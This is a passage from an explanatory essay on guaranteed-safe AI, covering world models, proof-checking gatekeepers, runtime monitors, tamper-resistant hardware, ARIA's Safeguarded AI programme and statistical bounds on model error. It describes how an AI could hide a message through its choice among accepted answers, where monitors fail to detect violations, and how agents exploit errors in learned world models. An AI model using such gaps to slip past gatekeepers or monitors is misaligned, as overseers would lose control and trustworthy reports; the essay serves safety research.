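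| 2 | A machine-learned range of cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature | Overflow is unlikely across the models that the AI system finds plausible |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | Overflow is unlikely if the experts' models are right |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | The tank doesn't overflow if the physics is right and the tank is as described |
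| 5 | None, because the proof covers every possible world | The tank doesn't overflow in any possible world |

Nobody could get the Level 5 certificate for the tank, because the tank has a second pipe in some possible worlds. A claim that holds in every possible world must be about the controller's own behaviour, for example that it never sends the open signal after the shut signal.

Level 4 has a similar limit. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that today's physics is accurate enough for this purpose, since its unsolved problems, such as quantum gravity, seem irrelevant to current AI systems. But the laws of physics don't specify how many pipes lead into a particular tank, so someone still has to inspect the tank.

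A single system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. The verifier has a separate scale, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for a person to read. Even the best proof about a Level 1 world model would show only that a simulated tank doesn't overflow.

### Allowing for errors in the world model

The framework requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. This assumes that nothing has been left out. The same assumption failed at Thule, and the proposals offer several ways to make it safer.

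The main proposal is to use a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, points out that such a model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be.

The tank's proof already uses this idea, because it allows any inflow up to 0.02 cubic metres a second. A more cautious designer could allow up to 0.05, but the threshold at which the controller orders the valve to shut would then have to be below 4.83 m. With a limit of 0.5, the threshold would have to be below 3.48 m, leaving nearly a third of the tank empty. A designer who assumed no limit would have to keep the valve shut permanently.

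The same idea works for probabilities. Suppose that on one day in 1,000 the tank overflows unless an operator hears an alarm and opens a drain. If she misses 1% of alarms, the tank overflows on one day in 100,000. Nobody knows her miss rate exactly, so a cautious model includes every rate from 0 to 10%. The verifier uses the worst of these, which gives a bound of one day in 10,000. If the model allows any miss rate, the bound rises to one day in 1,000, which holds for any operator only because it allows for one who misses every alarm.

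Developers can also shorten the period that a proof covers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time and switching to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period. A shorter period makes an error less likely if the model has some chance of being wrong at each step.

Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller runs only while a simpler one could still rescue the system. For example, an AI system could decide how to fill the tank while a gatekeeper checked at each reading that the simple controller could still keep the water below 5 m if it took over at the next reading. The gatekeeper would only have to look 30 seconds ahead, but the inflow limit would still have to hold for as long as the tank was in use. Checking only 30 seconds ahead can also miss slow damage, such as a plan that gradually wears out the valve over a year.

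The last protection is a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model during operation and triggers a fallback when they don't match. The fallback has to suit the system, since switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would be unsafe. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup controller that relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

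A monitor for the tank could compare readings taken 30 seconds apart. According to the world model, the readings can differ by at most 10 cm: 6 cm from the change in water level and 2 cm from sensor error in each reading. In the storm that raised the inflow to 0.05 cubic metres a second, they would differ by at least 11 cm, so the monitor would detect the discrepancy within 40 seconds. If the storm began with the water at 4.50 m, the valve would shut before the level passed 4.80 m.

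The monitor would not prevent every overflow. If the storm began just before the water reached the threshold, the controller would signal the valve to shut before the monitor detected the storm, and the level could still reach 5.07 m. In a smaller storm, with an inflow of 0.04, the readings might differ by only 8 cm, which looks normal, yet the level could reach 5.04 m. Comparing readings over a little more than two minutes would reveal any inflow large enough to cause an overflow, but the monitor would then react more slowly.

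### Gatekeepers and hardware that resists tampering

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro focused on the computer in a 2023 paper on provably safe systems. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both of them, explain this focus by noting that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

Omohundro proposes that the AI system supply both an answer and a proof that the answer meets the specification. Finding the proof may take enormous effort, but checking it takes little, and the checking program may need only a few hundred lines of code. Neither the AI system nor the data centre it runs on has to be trustworthy. If a faulty GPU corrupts the answer, the proof should no longer match, and the gatekeeper will reject the answer. This limits the machine-model gap to the few chips that run the checker and carry out its decision, instead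 of the thousands that run the AI system.

An AI system could still misuse a gatekeeper that accepts many different answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules all satisfy the specification, the system can hide a 10-bit message in its choice among them. Ammann would require a further proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

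The gatekeeper's hardware still has to work. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors. Each would have a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a procedure guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would then combine these components into larger systems and prove those correct too.

One protection against tampering is to erase secrets. Suppose a machine runs a job only after a chip inside it approves the job with a secret key. If sensors detect someone opening the case, the chip erases the key and the machine stops working, so the intruder can't make it do whatever they like.

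Omohundro also has a plan for memory that loses bits when a program accesses neighbouring rows too often. Ideally, manufacturers would build chips that provably match the machine model. For the faulty chips already in use, he proposes modelling the electrical effect, working out which access patterns cause it, and using AI to rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns.

These proposals continue the work of Computational Logic Inc., which extended proofs from programs down to gates. They have the same weakness at the lowest level, because a proof based on physics still needs an accurate model of the particular chip. Proofs about tampering also need a model of the attacker. Omohundro says designers would have to specify a class of adversaries and prove that none of them could succeed, which goes beyond common practice. An attacker with better tools than the designers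 imagined would expose a world-model gap in a proof about hardware.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, asked how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. It might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden extra circuit. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. Ammann replied that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system, but agreed that people would also need confidence that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

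### Objections from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software for the Perseverance rover would not fail because of bugs. The proof did not cover the physical landing in 2021 or the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of Mars mission risk to software, so flawless software would leave the other 80%. He expects proofs about physical systems to cover, at best, rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods.

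Omohundro answered that people rely on about five million bridges, some of them centuries old, because engineers have precise design rules and know when they apply. A computer could prove that a new design follows those rules. Another participant objected that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably make that happen while following every rule. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice may not withstand powerful adversaries, and argued that proofs should cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. The bridge example supports his claim that models can be reliable for a long time, but a proof would show only that a design follows the rules, and the evidence that those rules work comes from bridges that have stayed up.

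Dickson also thought that nobody could collect enough data to start a realistic simulation of a person. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain. Ammann replied that a precise prediction needs such data, but a bound often doesn't. Omohundro gave the example of a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. If friction is negligible, its speed v and its distance x from the resting point change constantly, but this total, its energy, stays the same:

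½mv² + ½kx² = constant

If someone pulls the weight 5 cm from its resting point and lets go, it will never move more than 5 cm away in either direction. Nobody has to calculate its position at a particular time to know this. When another participant doubted that minds allow such simplifications, Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but he thought people could still constrain them and prove that the constraints hold.

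Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework took shape, argued in a talk that nobody can reason about the billions of numbers inside a large neural network. Ammann largely agrees, but she and Omohundro reply that their proofs would be about the outputs or the world model, not the network.

He also argued that AI systems restricted to answering questions would be uncompetitive, and unstable because people can easily turn them into agents. Omohundro replied that AI systems which accept formal problems and return answers with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. But he conceded that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to cause harm. A gatekeeper protects people only from outputs that pass through it, just as the proof about the tank holds only if there is no second pipe.

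Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that supporters describe closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they discuss why it matters. Ammann had already accepted much of the point about feasibility. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems. She argues that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage, and that secure infrastructure would limit the harm from AI systems with no gatekeeper. This is a good case for the research, but it gives up on a guarantee about everything that a general-purpose AI system does.

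### Can a model of people be both safe and useful?

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They propose using an over-approximation, which is a set of possible behaviours for each person, and requiring the system to be safe for every behaviour in the set. Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". Another critic asked Ammann how anyone would construct one for human psychology.

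Constructing a sound one is easy, because the model can allow people to do anything physically possible. The difficulty is that the system may then have to do almost nothing. Suppose a self-driving car can brake instantly, losing 7 metres per second of speed each second, and must have stopped before anyone steps into its path. A person standing 1 m away who might set off at 8 metres per second, a fast sprint, could be there in an eighth of a second:

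7 × 0.125 ≈ 0.9 metres per second

The car would have to pass every pedestrian at about 3 km/h. If the model limits people beside a road to 2 metres per second, the car has half a second to stop and can pass at nearly 13 km/h. But this model is no longer sound, because some people run faster than that.

Proofs about aircraft make similar assumptions. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal analysis of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They proved part of the system safe under several assumptions, including that aircraft react correctly to its instructions, which could be false if a pilot is confused.

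Useful over-approximations do exist where a person's choices can't affect the claim. A proof about a login screen can allow the user to type anything, and a proof about network software can allow an attacker to send any message, which makes the theorem more valuable. Large numbers of people can also help, since a grid operator can set an upper bound on a city's demand for electricity without predicting any one household's. The bound still has to allow for many people using power at once, such as when they boil kettles at half-time in a televised match. Ammann says the approach suits problems like this better than those that depend on what particular people do.

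The method fails when harm comes through someone's beliefs or decisions. If the model allows a reader to believe anything and act on it in any way, almost any paragraph could lead to disaster, and the gatekeeper would have to reject nearly all of them. Narrowing the set of possible reactions requires a theory of how people respond to what they read, which the over-approximation was supposed to avoid.

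Dalrymple and colleagues argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system would need to predict the world well to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably. But people may not be able to inspect a model hidden inside a neural network. A verifier also has to rule out every message that might manipulate someone, while a manipulator needs to find only one that works.

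Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right about conversation and persuasion, and Ammann concedes this for chatbots. But if Hatfield-Dodds means that no useful over-approximation of people exists, he is wrong, because security proofs rely on such over-approximations. Supply chains and clinical trials are harder to judge because, although they involve many people, the decisions of individual managers and doctors could matter a great deal.

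### Does a monitor concede that there is no guarantee?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". His objection holds for an unconditional guarantee, because anyone who knew that the tank would never overflow would have no reason to watch it.

Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantees relative to a world model and say that its assumptions may hold only part of the time. If a proof shows that a tank won't overflow as long as the inflow stays below a limit, for example, it makes sense to measure the inflow. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that writing them down at least lets people check them.

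Engineers can also include the monitor and the backup controller in the proof, and prove that the whole system is safe even when the main controller's world model is wrong. For the tank, they would have to account for the medium-sized storms that the monitor can miss and the large ones that begin too late for it to help. They could lower the threshold or assume that such storms never happen.

With a monitor, the proof no longer requires the original model to be right, but any dangerous error has to show up in the measurements early enough for the backup to work. This assumption is often easier to believe than the original one, but it is much harder to believe when the harm appears late, can't be reversed or affects something that nobody measures.

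Some supporters have encouraged the stronger reading. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that however intelligent an AI system is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". But if something is impossible in the model and possible in the real world, the system can still do it. Another supporter sees the approach as one layer of protection among several, and agreed that this makes "guaranteed" a misnomer.

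### DNA synthesis: an approved list or a prediction of harm?

Laboratories can buy machines that make DNA to order, and many people worry that AI will help someone use one to produce a dangerous pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that would approve a requested sequence only if it could verify that the risk of harmful use was below a conservative limit. Its world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease.

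Dickson argued that nobody can build such a model. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person might require simulating about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, researchers working near the limits of the field simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had proposed something much simpler, a whitelist. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe and sign them cryptographically. The machine would check for a signature and refuse to make any unsigned sequence. The proof would cover only this refusal, so it would need no biology. It would depend mainly on the machine model, that is, on the signature check being correct, the key staying secret, and the protection against tampering working.

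The claim that the whitelist protects the public again depends on world-model assumptions. The board must have judged every sequence correctly, without being deceived or bribed. Approved products must remain safe when customers combine or alter them. People must also have no access to machines without the lock, although Omohundro himself complains that anyone can buy one for a few thousand dollars. A whitelist is easier to defend than a prediction because it relies on a board's judgement about particular sequences instead of a theory of disease, but researchers have to wait for the board to approve anything new they want to make.

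A prediction could give that researcher an answer at once, but the model would have to include every way a sequence might cause harm. Ammann suggested a cautious version that over-approximates one danger instead of simulating a whole body. It would reject anything that might help a virus enter human cells, even though this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Dickson had pointed out that a sequence could harm people in other ways, so even a perfect test for cell entry would rely on the assumption that other checks cover those harms.

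Dalrymple and colleagues also mention machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. These machines rely on a blacklist, so they will make any dangerous sequence that somebody forgets to list, whereas leaving a harmless sequence off a whitelist only inconveniences a customer.

### What ARIA's programme has demonstrated

Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. Another participant thought this was unfair so soon after the framework appeared, and pointed to projects funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

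The £59m Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first, was the most direct attempt to build the architecture. ARIA planned to combine scientific world models with proofs to make a gatekeeper, and to give AI quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) offered one organisation £18m to run all of the programme's machine-learning research.

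ARIA abandoned that part of the plan in late 2025. Ammann gives two reasons in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18m to tools that general-purpose AI agents could use for modelling and proof. An international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had also become less likely to arrive in time. Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it.

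According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This weakens the case for a gatekeeper, because people can avoid it if they can obtain the same AI system without one.

ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for applications that control physical systems, though existing projects continue. In one, a team led by the start-up HASH is studying pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for AI, which it is working with companies to build and test. The models are necessary for a guarantee about a supply chain, but they don't yet provide one.

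The programme's first priority is now cybersecurity. ARIA invited proposals, due by 1 July 2026, to build and verify security-critical software or to attack what other teams had built. It later opened a rolling call, before announcing the winners of the first call. Teams are to work in eight-week cycles and produce software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under explicit assumptions about attackers. A separate team will then try to break the software.

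Ammann cites as a precedent the earlier American programme that put seL4 on a helicopter. She chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and AI may greatly reduce the effort that proofs require. A cautious model of people can also be useful in this domain, since a proof can cover any input an attacker might send. The proofs still depend on assumptions about hardware, which can fail, as Spectre showed.

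Energy, transport and medical devices are still later targets. For some of these, Ammann describes a system with a main controller, a runtime monitor, a backup controller, and a certificate that covers all three together. The programme ends in 2027, and she expects other people to build its most important applications after that.

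## Can the size of each gap be bounded?

A certificate that depends on assumptions is more useful if the buyer knows how likely those assumptions are to fail. Suppose a proof shows that harm is impossible as long as both models are accurate, and the system runs for T steps. Suppose also that the computer departs from its machine model during the run with probability at most d, and that at each step the surroundings do something the world model forbids (a violation) with probability at most e.

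If harm happens, then either the computer departed from its model, or there was a violation at step 1, or at step 2, and so on. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so:

probability of harm ≤ d + T × e

This holds even if the events are connected. A storm that lasts for a hundred steps counts a hundred times, which just makes the bound higher than it needs to be. Many violations also do no harm, since the water tank can absorb a little more inflow than its model allows. "Harm" here means whatever the proof excludes, so the sum leaves out the intention gap, and polluted water would not count as harm.

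For the tank, 1,000 readings take just under three hours. Assume that d is 1 in 10 million for a run of that length, and that engineers have watched a million independent steps without seeing a violation. That record supports a value of e below about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. The bound is then:

0.0000001 + 1,000 × 0.000003 = 0.0030001

Nearly all of it comes from the world model, whose term is 30,000 times as large as the computer's. To make the two terms equal, engineers would have to show that e is below 1 in 10 billion, which would take about 30 billion clean steps, or 9,500 years at one reading every ten seconds.

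These figures compare what people can certify, not the true risks. If the tank stands where no storm could exceed the assumed inflow, the true e for storms is zero. A million steps without a violation can't show this, because even if e were 1 in a million, the chance of seeing no violation would be more than one in three.

The value of d is also an assumption. At the failure rate Lei and colleagues measured at ByteDance, a GPU would fail about once in 700,000 runs of this length, but the world term would still be about 2,000 times as large.

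Establishing d by watching a single computer would be no faster, because it would take 30 million clean runs, which is the same 30 billion steps. But 100,000 identical controllers could complete those runs in five weeks, if their faults are independent. Observations of tanks in different towns can't be pooled as easily, because the tanks' surroundings differ.

### Where "3 in a million" comes from

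If each step has probability e of a violation, the chance that n independent steps are all clean is (1 − e) multiplied by itself n times. For e = 3/n this comes to about 5% whenever n is large:

(1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.05

A larger e would make a clean record even less likely, so either e is below 3/n or the engineers got a result that had at most a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

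The rule of three requires the steps to be independent, although the sum d + Te does not. A million readings from the tank, taken ten seconds apart, span 116 days, and if it isn't raining at one reading, it probably won't be raining at the next. If there were 20 storms in those 116 days, the engineers have closer to 20 observations than a million for judging whether a storm will exceed the assumed inflow. The rule then allows up to 3 storms in 20 to exceed it.

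The rule also holds only if conditions stay the same. If a developer paves a field uphill, rain will run off faster and the old record will no longer describe the tank. Finally, the record has to include dangerous cases as often as they naturally occur. If the operators suspend the trial whenever forecasters issue a storm warning, even a large number of clean steps will provide no evidence about storms. An attacker who waits for the trial to end causes the same problem.

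### Testing for a billion hours

Engineers ran into these limits when they tried to show that software was reliable enough for aircraft. A frequently quoted requirement for airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that this isn't excessive, because a critical system that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

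Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a system. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single copy will run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies, testers could expect the first failure after 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

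They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees a system work for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will work for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion such hours first. An observer can justify more confidence only by having a prior reason to trust the system, for example because the developers' method has a good record. But if a method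 has succeeded n times out of n, similar reasoning gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again. After ten successes in a row, the next project would still have a 1 in 12 chance of failing.

A proof avoids much of this difficulty for the program itself, but not for the proof's assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce mistakes in proofs, but not to remove the possible mismatch between the formal description and the real world.

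Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, they could do the necessary testing in 16 days. This method works for a program because testers can supply inputs as fast as it can handle them, but it doesn't work for the weather, which nobody can speed up.

### Fitting the model's margins to recordings

Researchers have developed several ways to measure how far a model is from the system it describes. The simplest is conformance testing, which compares recordings of the real system with the behaviour the model allows. A single recording of behaviour the model doesn't allow refutes the model, while recordings that match it are evidence only about situations like the recorded ones.

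"Allows" can mean several things. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum that a disturbance pushes to the left or right, where it stays. Either position is possible at the first and second readings, but a left reading followed by a right one is not. The weakest kind of conformance checks only that each reading was possible when it was taken. This is enough to prove that the pendulum never goes too far, but not to prove claims about the order of events. When Lützow and colleagues fitted models of a simulated pendulum by this standard, the models allowed nearly all the individual readings in new recordings but couldn't reproduce any recording from start to finish.

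Set-based identification uses the recordings to build the over-approximation itself. Engineers start with an ordinary model, add unknown disturbances and measurement errors, and let an algorithm find ranges for these unknowns that are just large enough to account for every recording. The expected chance that a new recording falls outside the model is then at most

k ÷ (n + 1)

where n is the number of recordings and k is the number of ranges the algorithm can adjust. For the pendulum, k is 5. With 500 recordings, Lützow and colleagues could say with very high confidence (above 99.9999%) that the model would cover a new case with probability at least 95%. Raising this to 98% takes about 1,160 recordings. The method also worked on measurements from an industrial robot, where models fitted to 200 recordings covered about 98% of new ones.

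As with the rule of three, the formula's bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of recordings. Bounding the expected failure rate at 1 in 10 million would take 50 million recordings of the pendulum. The method also assumes that the recordings are independent samples from the conditions in which people will later use the model. Lützow and colleagues note that the guarantee does not hold if those conditions change.

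A study of car brakes shows how demanding this is in practice. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to six braking tests, and it also covered two tests they had held back. This was a fairly easy check, because both held-back tests used dry brakes, while the wet and corroded cases were among the six used for fitting. The researchers say that useful guarantees would need considerably more tests, under more varied conditions and brake commands. If engineers change the design, they have no statistical guarantee until they have recorded tests of the new version. Until then, the researchers suggest widening the ranges by a margin based on engineering judgement.

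### Conformal prediction and learned models

Conformal prediction needs no knowledge of how a model works. Suppose an engineer has predicted the tank's highest level on 99 days and noted the error each time. If nothing distinguishes the hundredth day from the others, each of the 100 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new error exceeds all the previous ones is at most 1 in 100. The engineer can therefore use the largest of the 99 errors as a safety margin.

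The method's assumption about the world is that nothing distinguishes that day from the others. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that the cases would be just as probable in any other order. It is weaker than independence, but a change in the climate or a new building uphill would still break it. The guarantee is also an average over all days. If storms come on fewer than 1% of days, the margin could be too small in every storm and the guarantee would still be true.

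*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies the idea to machines whose exact dynamics are unknown. It measures the mismatch between a simple model and the real motion, then tightens the planner's limits by that amount. The result holds for new planning problems from the same distribution as the old ones.

A neural network can learn the world model from camera images. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, trained a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and predict how an action would change them. These predictions serve as the world model for the guarantee. The researchers used conformal prediction to find a margin of error around each prediction, and the planner accepts only plans that stay safe for any error within the margins. A second network classifies states as safe or unsafe,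 so its errors need a margin too. They report that their method was safer and reached its goals more often than the methods they compared it with.

Nath and colleagues divide the permitted chance of a prediction error over a whole run by the number of steps, reversing the T × e calculation. A 1% chance over 1,000 steps allows a 1 in 100,000 chance at each step. The engineers then need at least 99,999 recorded transitions, because with fewer the method sets the margin to infinity.

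The planner might also make the errors larger than in the recordings, because it chooses where the system goes and might favour plans that look good only because the network is wrong about them. Nath and colleagues try to prevent this by recording varied, randomised movements and keeping the planner in regions the recordings cover. But they still have to assume that errors during operation are exchangeable with the recorded ones.

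Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that guarantees of this kind "collapse" once the surroundings change. They propose a version for a vehicle or robot moving among people and other traffic. Their method observes something that affects how the others behave, such as traffic density, generates artificial examples for that density, and widens the margin in case the examples are slightly wrong. The guarantee holds if the real behaviour differs from the examples by no more than an amount that somebody has to choose. That amount could be too small if drivers adopt new habits unrelated to density. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, use weighted data to extend error bounds beyond the situations in the recordings. They report better safety for a car and a quadcopter than with fixed error bounds, though their theory also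 has to account for the amount of data.

All these methods replace a guess about the world with measurements and a weaker assumption. That is progress for a system that people use repeatedly under similar conditions. But with hundreds or thousands of recordings, they can support upper bounds on the failure probability of a few per cent or a few tenths of a per cent, far above 1 in 10 million.

### What a monitor can and cannot detect

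A runtime monitor doesn't make violations rarer, but it can make them less dangerous. Suppose that, whenever a violation occurs, there is at most a probability m that the monitor misses it or the fallback acts too late. The bound becomes:

probability of harm ≤ d + T × e × m

where d now also covers the hardware of the monitor and the fallback. If m is 1%, the tank's world term falls from 0.003 to 0.00003, which would otherwise take a hundred times as many clean steps.

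However, engineers have to establish m. By the rule of three, showing that m is below 1% takes about 300 violations, all caught in time. If violations happen at most 3 times per million steps, collecting that many would take more than 30 years on average. They can instead cause violations deliberately by pumping extra water into the tank, but this tests the monitor only against violations they have thought of.

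A monitor can detect a violation only if the violation changes something the monitor measures. If the tank's level sensor develops a constant error of 10 cm, a monitor that compares successive readings will not detect the error after it has appeared, because the differences between readings remain correct. A second sensor of a different type would give a different reading, but that would not show which sensor was wrong. No water-level sensor would reveal a second pipe until water came through it.

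Assumptions about probabilities are even harder to monitor, because a single event rarely contradicts them. Suppose that in the world model an operator misses 1% of alarms, but she is tired and now misses 10%. One missed alarm is consistent with either rate. It could take dozens of alarms to tell the rates apart, and if alarms are rare, the tank may overflow before then.

A monitor can therefore show that a model is wrong now, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is right or will stay right.

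### When the argument is less reliable than the system

The sum d + Te assumes that the proof is sound and that the people who estimated d and e did so correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters for very small risks. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. The overall probability is then:

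P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk from the flawed case alone is then 1 in a million, a thousand times the risk the report calculated.

The same numbers would hardly change the tank's bound of 0.003. But if the engineers somehow completed their 30 billion clean steps, d and Te would add up to only 2 in 10 million, and the extra one in a million would be five times that. Beyond a certain point, more clean steps hardly reduce the total risk, so the engineers should check their reasoning instead.

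Flaws are common enough for this to be a practical concern. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They regard retractions as a lower bound on serious errors. Of the three kinds of error they describe, machine-checked proofs should greatly reduce mistakes in calculation, but not inadequate models or inadequate underlying theories.

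The weakest part of the calculation is the chance of harm if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly argued that even if engineers knew a proof was wrong, the system's failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. Ord and colleagues accept that uncertainty can, in general, make the true risk smaller than the estimate as well as larger, but they argue that when the estimate is close to zero, the true risk can't be much smaller.

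They recommend a second, independent argument, since both are less likely to be flawed than one alone. For the tank, a second team could prove the program correct again with different tools, but this would not help if both teams wrongly assumed that the tank has only one pipe. An engineer who walked around the tank looking for pipes would provide a more independent check.

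## Does a capable AI system change which gap matters more?

A bound such as d + Te assumes that violations of the world model happen by accident. Estimating e from past observations works only if the system will encounter the model's errors about as often as the observers did. An AI system that searches for good plans can encounter them far more often. Search can also find weak points in the machine model, so a capable system makes both gaps more dangerous. Capable AI may also make proofs much easier to produce, but proofs remove software faults more readily than mistakes about the system's surroundings.

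### How search finds a model's mistakes

Suppose an AI system proposes plans for filling the water tank, and a verifier accepts any plan with a predicted peak below 4.98 m. Among the possible plans are 1,000 that would really take the water to 5.03 m. The model's predictions are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm. One of these bad plans passes only if the model underestimates its peak by more than 5 cm, which happens about 0.6% of the time. Someone who submitted one at random would get it accepted about once in 160 attempts. But if the errors are independent, the number of bad plans that would pass is about

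1,000 × 0.0062 ≈ 6

A system that keeps submitting plans until one passes may well find one of the six, even if it intends no harm and the model is no less accurate than before. In the bound, e would have to be the error rate for the plans this system chooses, and nobody can learn that rate from plans chosen another way.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports a case of this in a video game where monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to about 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network on recordings of random play until it could imitate the game, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving in a certain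 way.

In one version, where the network's predictions were almost free of randomness, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, where an agent that moved at random averaged 210. Search doesn't fully explain this difference, because the monsters in that version of the imitation never fired, whatever the agent did. Adding randomness made the imitation harder to exploit. At the best setting, the agent averaged 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game.

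*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such problems. It defines a model as exploitable if one way of acting ranks above another in the model but below it in reality. Its theorem covers systems that have finitely many states and actions and can vary their behaviour continuously. Every model of such a system is exploitable unless it ranks all the ways of acting in their true order, or they all tie in either the model or reality. The misranked options may differ only trivially, so the theorem doesn't by itself show that anything bad will happen.

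A second theorem deals with larger mistakes. Suppose a system earns between 0 and 1 point at each step. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any next event, over every situation and action. The model will never prefer one option by more than a point when reality prefers the other by more than a point, as long as the system looks no further ahead than

1 + 1/√δ steps

This is an effective distance, because the system discounts later points instead of ignoring them. If δ is 1/81, the system can look 10 steps ahead. To look 100 steps ahead, it needs a δ of 1/9,801, or a model 121 times as accurate.

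The quantity δ is a worst case. A model could predict 99.99% of recorded events correctly and still be completely wrong about a situation that nobody recorded, and a planner's objective may favor actions that lead to that situation.

### Repairing the model with real experience

Recent work suggests that the problem persists but that developers can reduce it. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained an agent to control a team of five heroes in a battle game, using only a learned model of the game. At first the agent won no real games. With longer practice episodes and different rewards it won about a third, but its performance collapsed with further training. In a typical case, it fell from about 30 wins in 60 games to eight or fewer within six updates.

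None of Kieto's measurements inside the model tracked the collapse. The agent was learning to avoid fights because the model overestimated the reward for avoiding them. The model had predicted the number of fallen towers well on its training games, but on the agent's own games it predicted 1.79 times the real number.

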